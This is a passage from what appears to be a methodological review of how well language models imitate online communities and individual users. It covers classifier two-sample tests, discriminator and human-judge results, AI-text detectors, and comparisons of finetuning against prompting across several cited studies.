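A model's text can also be further from each of two rival groups' writing than the groups' writing is from each other. Cirulli and colleagues studied the two main Reddit forums for supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton during the 2016 US presidential election. They selected 387 users of the Trump forum and 100 users of the Clinton forum, with more than 5,000 comments from 2016 for each forum. They gave GPT-4 the thread up to each comment and asked it to rewrite the comment. One version of the prompt also included the user's comments from 2015. The other three included no history, an invented comment supporting the forum's candidate, or an invented comment opposing the candidate.

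The researchers found it hard to distinguish real comments from generated ones by reading random samples. They then embedded the comments with an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per text, averaged the embeddings for each user, and drew a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. On this map, the real users of the pro-Trump and pro-Clinton forums formed a single cluster, clearly separate from GPT-4's imitations of them.

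Maps of this kind can distort large distances, so the map alone would be weak evidence. But average cosine distances in the full embedding space also separate the real comments from the generated ones. The separation remained with a different embedding model and with more random sampling from GPT-4.

Cirulli and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to sort the averaged embeddings into real users and the four kinds of imitation. Its F1 score for real users was 0.99 in both forums, while its scores for the imitations ranged from 0.62 to 0.83. It often confused one kind of imitation with another but hardly ever classified an imitation as a real user. Averaging makes imitations easier to detect, because the peculiarities of single comments cancel out and any consistent patterns in the model's writing remain. The scores therefore don't measure how well a classifier could identify a single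 comment.

This study prompted GPT-4 rather than finetuning it, so a finetuned model might have come closer to the real users. He et al. found a similar pattern for emotions, where liberals and conservatives resembled each other more than most models resembled either. On both measures, the groups' similarities seem to outweigh their differences. A model that moves closer to a group's posts may therefore only have become more like people in general, unless its distance to the rival group has shrunk less.

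## Can a classifier still tell human text from generated text?

A post can have every feature that sets a community apart and still be obviously machine-written. For example, a keto model might use the community's slang and favourite subjects but always write three tidy sentences and end with an encouraging remark. A community-origin classifier would label these posts as keto because it can only choose between communities. Researchers can instead train a discriminator on human and generated texts to tell the two apart, and its accuracy on new texts shows how easily it can do so.

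### The classifier two-sample test

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to run one with a classifier:

1. Take equal numbers of human and generated texts, and label each with its origin.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
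3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Calculate the share of test texts that it labels correctly.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%, allowing for chance.

If a model wrote exactly like the group, no classifier could do better than guessing. The human-human floor is therefore chance accuracy, which researchers know in advance, unlike the floor for the Fréchet distance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab checked the classifier test on papers from a machine learning conference, with 500 trials for each comparison. The test wrongly found a difference between two samples of Bayesian inference papers in 0.2% of trials, and it distinguished Bayesian inference papers from neuroscience papers in every trial.

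The accuracy also has a concrete meaning. For every possible text *x*, take the smaller of its probabilities under the human distribution *P* and the generated distribution *Q*, and add these up. The sum is the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no text in common. The best possible classifier always picks the likelier source, and its accuracy is

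best accuracy = 1 − overlap / 2

Apart from sampling error, a real classifier can't be more accurate than the best possible one, so an accuracy of 0.90 means that the overlap is at most 20%. If the accuracy is 0.50, a better classifier might still find a difference, so the overlap isn't necessarily 100%.

A classifier can also detect missing variety. In the earlier example, 70% of a forum's posts share recipes and 30% complain, while the model writes only recipes. The overlap is 0.7, so a classifier can reach an accuracy of at most 0.65, which it does by labelling every complaint as human and every recipe as generated.

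### How many texts the test needs

When a classifier is only guessing, its correct labels are like heads in a series of coin tosses. With *n* test texts, its accuracy varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. At the usual 5% significance level, the accuracy must exceed 0.5 by 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.8225/√*n*. For a measured accuracy of 52%, this requires

0.02 > 0.8225/√*n*, so *n* > (0.8225/0.02)² ≈ 1,691

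Even with 1,691 texts, a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% would pass the threshold only about half the time, because its measured accuracy falls below 52% as often as above it. A formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives the number of texts needed for an 80% chance of passing:

| True accuracy | Test texts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 3,900 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |

The training texts are in addition to these. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this split as one reason the method does not suit small datasets.

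The same arithmetic applies to human judges. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged whether each of 64 transcripts came from a real user or an AI, and were right 51.6% of the time. *PersonaForge* concludes that they could not reliably tell the difference, but with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, their true accuracy could be anywhere from 39% to 64%. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators made 312 judgements comparing real and simulated users of coding assistants. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). *SWE-Together* treats the two as generally indistinguishable because the interval includes 50%, but it also includes 41%, which would mean that the annotators were right 59% of the time.

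### When the accuracy is misleading

A low accuracy may only mean the classifier is weak. For example, a classifier that only counts single words could never separate real posts from the same posts with their words shuffled, although a reader could. More flexible classifiers can find subtler patterns, but they need more training data. *ConvApparel* (2026), a study of simulated shoppers, found that its classifier improved rapidly with more training examples and reached an accuracy of 0.99 on the full dataset. A classifier trained on only a few examples would have made the same simulators look much more realistic.

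A classifier may reach high accuracy by detecting a trivial difference. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied the test to image pixels, it separated generated images from real photographs almost perfectly, however good the generated images looked. The generators had left a faint checkerboard pattern in every image. When the researchers instead gave the classifier features extracted from the images by a network trained on natural photographs, the test could distinguish better generators from worse ones.

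Classifiers often use length as a shortcut for telling human text from generated text, so *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trims each human text and its machine counterpart to the same number of tokens. If a group's members write short posts and the model writes long ones, trimming hides a real failure of imitation. But it also helps a researcher find out whether the texts differ in other ways.

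Other shortcuts come from a study's design. In the six-community Twitter data, a classifier could probably tell the human tweets from the generated ones by the words for the 27 assigned topics alone, even if the style matched perfectly. To find such shortcuts, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining which features most affect the classifier's predictions and which examples it labels most confidently. A researcher can then remove a suspicious feature from both corpora and retrain the classifier.

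### Simulated customers in technical support

Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with discriminators, an AI judge and human judges in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*. The researchers, from the telecommunications company Orange, finetuned six small language models on 87,677 real technical support chats. Each model learned to play both the customer and the assistant, following a short role description that GPT-4o mini wrote for each chat. For comparison, the researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to play the same roles without finetuning it.

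Each model did two tasks. In the first, it wrote the customer's next message at some point in a real chat. In the second, it generated a whole conversation by playing both roles. The researchers trained a separate discriminator for each model and task, on half real and half generated text. The main discriminator was a finetuned mmBERT, a multilingual language model. It read the chat up to and including the customer's real or generated message in the first task, and the whole conversation in the second.

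| Who wrote the text | Discriminator, single messages | Discriminator, whole conversations | AI judge, customer coherence in whole conversations (0–5) | People, realism (Elo) | People, customer coherence (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | – | 4.52 | 1111 | 1056 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 0.779 | 0.977 | 4.82 | 1103 | 1064 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.800 | 0.998 | 4.77 | 992 | 944 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.636 | 0.986 | 4.43 | 947 | 897 |
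| Qwen2.5 0.5B Base | 0.860 | 0.994 | 4.78 | – | – |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.880 | 0.998 | 4.65 | – | – |
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.889 | 0.998 | 4.44 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini (prompted) | 0.929 | 1.000 | 4.98 | 845 | 1036 |

On single messages, the discriminator's accuracy was 0.636 to 0.889 for the finetuned models and 0.929 for GPT-4o mini. On whole conversations, it was nearly perfect for every model. Even Qwen Instruct's accuracy of 0.977 implies that real and generated conversations overlap by at most about 5%.

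Some of this increase comes from having more text. The average chat has 20 turns, about half of them by the customer. If a discriminator labelled 11 of Qwen's messages independently, with an accuracy of 0.779 on each, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. The scores for whole conversations are also so close to the maximum that they hardly help to rank the models. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had the same problem with images, and suggested comparing how quickly the classifier's accuracy rises during training.

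Typos and informal spelling can't explain the whole difference. Veyret and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini translate all the texts into polite English, then trained a simpler classifier that counts sequences of one to three words. It still reached 0.961 on Qwen Instruct's conversations, compared with 0.975 before translation.

For the human evaluation, 16 volunteers from the company chose the more realistic conversation in each pair or called it a draw. The researchers turned the 333 votes into Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. On the usual Elo scale, the 8-point gap between real conversations and Qwen Instruct's means the real ones would win about 51% of comparisons, and the 266-point gap between real conversations and GPT-4o mini's means they would win about 82%.

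The evidence for a near tie is fairly weak, though. The votes covered ten possible pairings, so perhaps 33 compared Qwen Instruct directly with real conversations. A win rate estimated from 33 votes has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, although Elo ratings also use indirect comparisons. Some of the volunteers were not experts in technical support and may have missed unrealistic troubleshooting steps.

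Still, a discriminator can identify a synthetic conversation that looks real to a person. Veyret and colleagues suggest that synthetic conversations may each be plausible but, like the recipes in the forum example, unrepresentative of real conversations as a whole. They add that the discriminators may have used irrelevant features.

### Why the judges disagreed about Gemma and GPT-4o mini

Gemma's single messages were the hardest to detect, but people rated its conversations as less realistic than those of Qwen Instruct or Llama. Its messages were at least as varied as real ones, with 90% of their word sequences unique, compared with 86% for real customers. But Gemma played the assigned customer poorly. The AI judge gave its single messages the lowest scores of any model for preserving the intent of the real message (2.41 out of 5) and following the role description (3.41).

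The discriminator for single messages was given the chat so far but not the role description, so a message that some customer might have written could look real even if it didn't fit the description. In a whole conversation, each message builds on the model's earlier ones, so mismatches with the description can accumulate. The majority vote calculation supports this explanation. A vote over 11 independent labels, each with an accuracy of 0.636, would be right 83% of the time, but the discriminator for whole conversations reached 98.6%. A trained classifier can combine evidence better than a simple vote, and this one was also given the assistant's messages, but a gap this large suggests that Gemma made new mistakes when continuing its own conversation. People also gave Gemma the lowest rating for coherence.

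The AI judge, GPT-4o mini, rated its own conversations as the most coherent and Gemma's as the least. Veyret and colleagues suspect that it prefers its own writing. Its ranking also measures coherence, which is different from realism. Real customers are not perfectly coherent, and scored only 4.52. GPT-4o mini's score of 4.98 is the furthest from theirs, while Gemma's 4.43 is one of the closest. The volunteers also rated GPT-4o mini's customers as nearly as coherent as real ones, but found its conversations the least realistic. The AI judge therefore disagrees with people less than its ranking suggests.

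### A commercial detector and trained discriminators

A discriminator does not have to be trained on the model it tests. Naous and colleagues scored their finetuned UserLM models with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, using 2,000 opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens from each source. The average likelihood of human authorship was 90% for real users, 80% for UserLM-8b and 79% for the smaller UserLM-1b. Prompted assistant models scored between 0% and 3%.

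By this measure, finetuning removes most of the difference between simulated and real users. But Naous and colleagues point out that such detectors focus on the style of AI assistants, whose writing is the most common kind of machine text. A high score may therefore mean only that a model does not write like an assistant.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of discriminator matters. They scored simulated users with a newer version of Pangram, a general discriminator trained on the output of many simulators, and specific discriminators each trained on one simulator. The table shows how human the texts looked on average, from 0 to 100.

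| Who wrote the user's messages | Pangram | General discriminator | Specific discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 85.1 | 84.3 | 96.4 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 59.2 | 36.1 | 9.4 |
| UserLM-2.0 after finetuning only | 50.7 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| UserLM-8B | 40.2 | 23.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (prompted) | 8.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

The specific discriminators showed the largest gap between real and simulated users for all four simulators. The ranking also depends on the discriminator. The final version of UserLM-2.0 scores as more human than its finetuned-only version on Pangram, but less human on the other two. UserLM-8B's score of 40.2 is half its Pangram score in the earlier study, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier study used only opening messages, while Gul and colleagues combined a user's messages until they exceeded 100 words.

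Gul and colleagues gave their discriminators only the user's messages. When they included the assistant's replies, the discriminators could identify the simulated conversations perfectly, because different assistants have different styles. This probably also affected the customer study, where the discriminator was right every time when Qwen Instruct played the customer and GPT-4o mini the assistant. The figures for whole conversations therefore partly measure how realistic the assistant is.

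### What people and classifiers pick up

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) simulated people who contact merchants through a mobile app. Annotators saw 500 pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, along with the user's profile, and had to choose the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when the user was simulated by general-purpose models, 61.8% by a model with only supervised finetuning, and 49.5% by TRACER-7B, which had a further stage of training. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the 49.5% is much stronger evidence of chance performance than the result in *PersonaForge*.

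The annotators also selected reasons why a simulated user seemed non-human. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they chose a lack of human imperfections such as typos in 97% of cases, too much information at once in 87%, and excessive cooperativeness in 81%. For TRACER-7B, the figures were 3%, 0.8% and 27%. The annotators had written instructions to look for these signs, so the percentages may partly reflect the instructions.

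A person can see all of these features in a single conversation, but can't see how common a behavior is among real users. The model with supervised finetuning only illustrates this. Its simulated users gave the merchant their contact details in 12.2% of conversations, compared with 51.2% for real users. Suppose a judge always chose the conversation in which the user gives contact details, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. This judge would be right

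0.5 + (0.512 − 0.122)/2 = 69.5%

of the time, assuming that the rates in the 500 pairs were the same as in the full test set. This simple rule beats the annotators' 61.8%. They could see whether a user gave contact details, but the task didn't tell them how often real users do. A discriminator can learn this from its training examples.

Gul and colleagues measured other differences that are easier to see in a large collection. Real users used a median of 34 words to convey each part of their goal, compared with 83 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 204 for UserLM-8B. Real users' first messages also revealed about 56% of their goal, compared with 70% to 77% for two prompted models.

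People also tend to assume that text is human. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites several studies in which people recognised machine text with 50% to 55% accuracy. It also describes a study in which people correctly identified 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of generated ones. With equal numbers of each, those rates would give an accuracy of about 50%, the same as labelling two thirds of the texts human at random.

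People sometimes choose generated text over real text more often than not. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed people a user's past messages and two possible replies, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. They collected 600 judgements for each model on Reddit discussions and on chats with AI assistants. On Reddit, people chose the finetuned model's reply over the real one 41% of the time. In the chats, they chose another model's replies 57% of the time, with a margin of error of five points.

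The target is 50%, so a rate of 57% also indicates a mismatch. The model may be caricaturing real users by exaggerating the traits people expect of them.

### How far the judges agree

Human judges often disagree. In *DIAL* (2025), annotators tried to pick out the real conversation in each pair. For each annotator, the researchers ranked four simulators by how often they fooled that person. Agreement between these rankings was 0.39 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The annotators were members of the research team who already knew the simulators, because spotting the real conversation depends on knowing each simulator's quirks. People without this experience might well have produced different rankings.

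Discriminators agree with people to some extent. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) had 16 annotators judge 87 customer service conversations. They labelled simulated users as human 80.4% of the time, real users 80.0% of the time, and a simpler simulator's users 46.5% of the time. The discriminator's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the human judgements, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in those judgements, although the paper calls the correlation strong. In the customer study, the mmBERT discriminator for whole conversations and the volunteers agreed on the best and worst of the four models that people rated, but ranked Gemma and Llama in opposite order.

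Even if judges agreed closely, they could still be wrong. In *ConvApparel*, human raters and an AI judge estimated how satisfied and frustrated shoppers were. The raters and the AI judge tended to agree with each other, but both struggled to predict what the shoppers themselves had reported.

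## Does finetuning bring text closer to the group than prompting does?

Finetuning usually brings a model's text closer to real posts than a prompt without real posts does. When the prompt includes real posts, the evidence conflicts. On most measures, Chu and colleagues' finetuned models beat a baseline with 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. Other researchers found that finetuning adds little to a good prompt, or even makes the output easier to detect. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers gave the baseline, which models they started from, how they measured closeness and whose posts they trained on.

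### Finetuning on top of a detailed prompt

The main evidence against finetuning comes from Pagan and colleagues. They had nine open models, most with 4 to 8 billion parameters, write one-sentence replies to real posts. The test covered 250 users on X, 492 on a Reddit politics forum and 59 on Bluesky, with 20 replies each. Each Bluesky "user" is a cluster of similar accounts, so that part of the study comes close to imitating a group.

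Each of the five configurations described earlier adds one element to the one before it. The researchers trained a discriminator for each configuration and recorded how its accuracy changed (lower accuracy is better).

| Element added | Change in the discriminator's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | Almost none, or slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
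| Relevant material from the user's past posts | About 2 to 10 points lower |
| Finetuning | Lower for some models, higher for others |

With only a description of the user in the prompt, accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. The best configuration for each model typically lowered it by about 10 points, to between 75% and 85% for models without instruction tuning. Even an accuracy of 75% means human and generated replies overlap by at most half.

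Finetuning mostly helped the instruction-tuned models, which had been the easiest to detect, but it made several other models noticeably easier to detect. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters did no better than much smaller models.

These results show what finetuning adds to a prompt that already contains a description, ten examples and retrieved posts. The study did not test a finetuned model with a plain prompt, so it is unclear whether finetuning alone would beat examples alone. Some of the losses may also have occurred because the prompts differed from those used in finetuning, if the training examples lacked the description and the retrieved posts.

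### The cues that remained

To find out what identified the replies as machine-generated, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on interpretable features, such as word counts, emojis and toxicity scores. When the prompt contained only a description of the user, toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. On X, hashtag and emoji counts also helped a lot.

In the best configurations, hashtags and emojis mattered much less, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Toxicity became more important on X and Reddit. This doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse at matching it, because a feature can rise in the ranking when others stop being useful. The ranking also doesn't show whether the models' words were too long or too short, or their replies too mild or too hostile.

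The researchers also compared the vocabulary of the replies in 194 categories, such as affection, aggression and politics. On X, the number of categories that often differed from human replies fell from roughly 15 to 20 to just 7, and only three of the nine models still showed any of these differences. Replies still differed in positive emotion on Bluesky and X, and in negative emotion on Reddit. Two of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, were among the hardest for a discriminator to detect, so a model can be hard to detect and still get the emotional tone wrong.

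Comparisons between the platforms are less reliable because statistical significance depends on sample size. Bluesky had the fewest differing categories and Reddit the most, but Bluesky also had the fewest replies (1,180) and Reddit the most (9,840).

### Does sounding human cost meaning?

Pagan and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each generated reply and the real one. Replies from the configurations that were hardest to detect were less similar to the real replies than those from the prompt with only a description. The median similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.16 on X, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit, and from 0.34 to either 0.28 or 0.26 on Bluesky (the paper gives both figures). The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the person would have said.

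They then had each model write 20 candidate replies to every post. One procedure picked the candidate whose embedding was closest to that of the real reply. Another used a classifier to pick the candidate that looked most human, based on features such as length, punctuation and toxicity. The table shows the median similarity to the real reply.

| Platform | Best configuration, no selection | Closest in meaning | Most human-like |
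|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.26 or 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Picking the most human-like candidate typically lowered the discriminator's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, though never to 50%. Picking the candidate closest in meaning had a less consistent effect on detection. The two procedures chose the same candidate only about 5% to 10% of the time.

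This experiment is weaker evidence for a trade-off than it seems. The two procedures would pick the same one of the 20 candidates 5% of the time if meaning and style were unrelated, and less often if they conflicted. The observed rate therefore suggests that the two qualities are nearly independent. The table fits this reading, because picking the most human-like candidate gave about the same similarity as no selection. The large gains in the "closest in meaning" column come from a procedure that uses the real reply, so nobody could use it to write new posts.

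The drop in similarity between configurations is better evidence, but part of it may arise because the measure tends to give bland replies higher scores. Wang and colleagues found a related effect on Reddit, where GPT-5's replies scored high on similarity to the real ones but looked much less human. They suspect that GPT-5's replies scored high because they were wordy and so covered more of the points in the real ones.

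Wang and colleagues also show that training for human-likeness need not reduce similarity. They trained copies of a finetuned Qwen3 8B further, rewarding one when an AI judge had trouble telling its reply from the user's real one, and another when its reply had similar content to the real one. In a test on 100 users from a dataset that neither copy had trained on, the first scored 0.319 for similarity and the second 0.313, compared with 0.179 before the extra training. The first copy's replies also looked the most human.

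The judge in this experiment used the user's history and the conversation to assess whether a reply suited the user's goals. A reply with the right style but the wrong content would presumably have received a low reward. The classifier that picked among the 20 candidates used only surface features, so it did not select for replies that made sense in context.

### Replies in German and English

Münker and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about finetuning. They finetuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples of political replies on X, separately for German and English. Training took about 100 minutes per language on one graphics card. They generated replies to 1,000 tweets in each language, with and without finetuning. The prompt always included three of the user's earlier exchanges. None of the test users had contributed to the training data.

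The researchers embedded the replies, sorted them into clusters, and compared how each corpus was distributed across the clusters. A similarity of 1 means that the corpora have the same proportion of replies in each cluster. Finetuning raised the similarity to human replies from 0.80 to 0.97 in German and from 0.90 to 0.96 in English. It also brought the replies closer to human ones in both languages on three other sets of features: style and complexity, grammar, and topic and emotion. The prompted model used conjunctions differently from people, which the researchers took as a sign of overly complex sentences, and it expressed positive emotions too often.

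These other three comparisons use only the average of each feature, so they can't detect missing variety. They also leave little room for improvement on topic and emotion, where even the prompted replies scored about 0.97 in both languages. Without a human-human floor, it is hard to tell how much the remaining gap matters.

A classifier could partly distinguish between human, prompted and finetuned replies. Its best average F1 score was 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. It was better at recognising the prompted replies, based on the F1 score for each source.

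| Source of the reply | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Finetuned model | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Human | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The classifier could also detect some difference between human and finetuned replies, since its F1 scores for both were above 0.5. It would have scored 0.5 on each if it had recognised every prompted reply and guessed at random for the rest. This is compatible with a cluster similarity of 0.97, which does not measure differences within clusters.

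### Finetuning on ordinary tweets

*When Detection Fails* reports one of the largest effects of finetuning. The researchers started with 11,000 human tweets about 11 controversial topics, such as abortion, Brexit and climate change. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet, and four models then wrote a new tweet from each summary. The researchers finetuned the same models on 800 or 2,000 tweets about random topics and repeated the writing step. As another baseline, they showed a human tweet to the models that had not been finetuned and asked for ten variations with the same meaning.

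The table shows the accuracy of discriminators that the researchers trained separately on each model's output.

| Model | Prompt with topic and stance | Prompt with a human tweet | Finetuned on 800 tweets | Finetuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 87.3% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 91.1% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 83.8% |

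Most of the improvement came from the first 800 tweets. Finetuning also made the tweets harder for people to recognise. In a test with 250 participants, accuracy fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 54% for its finetuned version.

Comparing the tweets' linguistic features helps to explain these results. The study's effect size is the share of pairs in which the generated tweet has more of a feature than the human one, minus the share in which it has less. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that neither the generated nor the human tweets tend to have more of the feature.

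| Feature | GPT-4o | Finetuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters relative to lower case | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |

Finetuning removed most of the excess length and nearly all of the excess emojis. It had little effect on capital letters, and it turned an excess of hashtags into a shortage. The finetuned model may have learned to match the number of hashtags in its training tweets, and that number may have been too low for the test. The human tweets in the comparison were about subjects such as #MeToo and the Women's March, where hashtags are probably more common than in tweets on random topics.

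### A better prompt leaves less to gain

In *When Detection Fails*, the benefit of finetuning depends heavily on which prompt it is compared with. For GPT-4o, finetuning lowers the discriminator's accuracy by 28 points compared with the prompt that describes a topic and stance, but by only 15 points compared with the prompt that contains one human tweet. Adding the tweet also removes almost half of finetuning's advantage for the other three models.

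Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, measured this dependence more systematically. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on replies by 3,800 English-speaking X users and tested it on 650 others. They varied what the prompt said about the user, finetuning and testing a model with each kind of prompt. The table shows the average embedding distance between each generated reply and the real one, where lower is closer.

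| Information about the user in the prompt | Without finetuning | With finetuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 | 0.197 |
| A biography written by another model | 0.513 | 0.407 | 0.106 |
| Up to 29 earlier exchanges | 0.428 | 0.399 | 0.029 |
| Biography and earlier exchanges | 0.420 | 0.397 | 0.023 |

Finetuning helped with every prompt, but the gain was more than eight times as large with no user information as with the fullest prompt. The finetuned model given no user information (0.418) did about as well as the original model given a biography and the user's own exchanges (0.420). Much of the benefit of those exchanges probably came from showing the original model how people reply on X, rather than anything specific to the user. The original model's replies were 4.4 times as long as real ones when it was given no information, and 1.1 times as long when the prompt included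 earlier exchanges.

This pattern fits the results of Pagan and colleagues, who added finetuning to a prompt that already contained examples and retrieved posts. It fits the Twitter study less well, because 250 tweets should have been enough for the baseline to learn the typical length and informality of a tweet. The weaknesses of that prompt, described earlier, may have limited what the baseline learned. Testing the finetuned model with the same 250 tweets in its prompt would show whether a model learns the same things from finetuning as from examples.

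### The starting model

Instruction tuning gives a model the polite, complete and wordy style of an assistant. Finetuning on posts can remove this style, so it has more room to improve instruction-tuned models than models that never acquired the style. Münker and colleagues, Schwager and colleagues and *When Detection Fails* all finetuned instruction-tuned models. Pagan and colleagues tested both kinds and found the losses mainly among models without instruction tuning.

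Models that start out worse also tend to gain more. In the English test by Schwager and colleagues, Qwen3's replies were 62% too long before finetuning, compared with 11% for Llama 3.1. After finetuning, both models' replies were slightly too short and had about the same number of word sequences in common with real replies. A researcher who tested only Qwen3 would therefore report a larger benefit from finetuning than one who tested only Llama 3.1, even though the two finetuned models were almost equally good.

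Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, found a smaller improvement in whole discussion threads, which are easier to detect than single replies. They sorted Bluesky users into 25 clusters, finetuned a version of each model for every cluster, and let the versions talk to each other on a simulated social network. A discriminator detected 99.99% of the threads written by the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B when it was given a short prompt and a personality description, and 95.3% of the threads written by its finetuned versions.

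Models without instruction tuning can still produce easily detected text after finetuning. In the same study, the discriminator identified 94.7% of the threads by finetuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 99.5% of those by finetuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, and neither model had instruction tuning. The researchers compared results with and without finetuning only for Qwen, so the study doesn't show how much finetuning helped the other models.

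### The right mix of replies or the right reply

The choice of measure can change the answer even when the data and the model are nearly the same. Münker et al. and Schwager et al. both used Qwen3 8B and, apparently, the same collection of German political tweets. In Münker et al., finetuning brought the clusters of replies much closer to the human ones, raising the score from 0.80 to 0.97. In Schwager et al., the average distance between a generated reply and the real one hardly changed, from 0.509 to 0.512.

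Both results can be true, because a model can produce the right mix of replies overall without matching them to the right tweets. The prompts may also explain part of the difference, since the second study gave the model a biography and up to 29 exchanges instead of three. The comparison of clusters is more relevant to a researcher who wants a corpus that resembles a community's posts. If the goal is to simulate users reacting to each other, the replies also have to fit the posts they answer.

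Schwager and colleagues found that finetuning made generated Luxembourgish comments more like real ones in form but less like them in content. Before finetuning, the comments that Ministral 8B wrote for a news website were about three times as long as real ones. Afterwards, they were only 8% longer than real ones and shared more word sequences with them. However, their embedding distance from the real comments rose from 0.583 to 0.597, and the distance rose for the other two models as well. The researchers suggest that the models were too weak in Luxembourgish and learned the form of the comments without their meaning. Shorter comments also have less room to mention the article's topic, which could increase the distance by itself.

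Results also depend on which detector a study uses. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The commercial detector Pangram flagged as AI-written 97% of the excerpts by models prompted with instructions and examples, but 3% of those by versions of GPT-4o finetuned on an author's complete works.

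*When Detection Fails* shows how misleading general detectors can be, so this result may not be as far ahead of those on social media as it looks. The accuracy of GPTZero, another commercial detector, fell from 94.5% on GPT-4o's tweets to 49.4% on those of the version finetuned on 2,000 tweets. GPTZero could not tell the finetuned model's tweets from human ones, but a discriminator trained on that model's tweets still reached 71.6% accuracy.

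### Learning a person, a group or a platform

A finetuned model can learn only what its training posts have in common. Posts from thousands of unrelated users mostly share the platform's style and usual subjects, while posts from one person can also share that person's habits.

For a single author, finetuning can work very well. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers with graduate training in creative writing compared AI excerpts with excerpts by expert human writers imitating the same author. The odds that they would judge the AI version closer to the author's style were 0.16 with prompting and 8.16 with finetuning, where 1 means no preference. Because the human excerpts were also imitations, this does not show that the AI excerpts matched the author's own writing. The amount of text by each author made little difference to the results.

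*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to compare a finetuned model, models that looked up relevant old messages, and combinations of both. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the replies by how likely they were to be genuine. Finetuning helped more with the style of everyday chat, while looking up messages helped more with personal opinions. Of the models, the combinations did best, but the raters still ranked the volunteer's real replies first most often.

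Five strangers who had read only a short profile ranked some of the AI replies above the real ones. They did not know the volunteer, so they could judge only whether a reply seemed plausible for someone with that profile. A study of one person cannot show how common these results are, but it suggests that finetuning and examples in the prompt can complement each other.

Groups are harder to assess because a model can get closer to a group's posts just by learning how people write on the platform. In *When Detection Fails*, the models' text became much harder to detect after training on random tweets, which didn't teach them about any particular group. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained on separate clusters of users, but their discriminator only distinguished people from machines, so it could not show whether each version wrote like its own cluster.

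Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, studied personality, a trait that people share across platforms. They finetuned two small instruction-tuned models on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality. Three AI judges found the finetuned models no better at playing the personalities than the original models given the same kind of instructions. The judges rated how well the text expressed a personality, which may reward caricature.

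Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) argue in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that researchers should measure a simulation's realism in the setting they fitted its models for. A good result for political replies on X is therefore not enough reason to trust a model of a dieting community.

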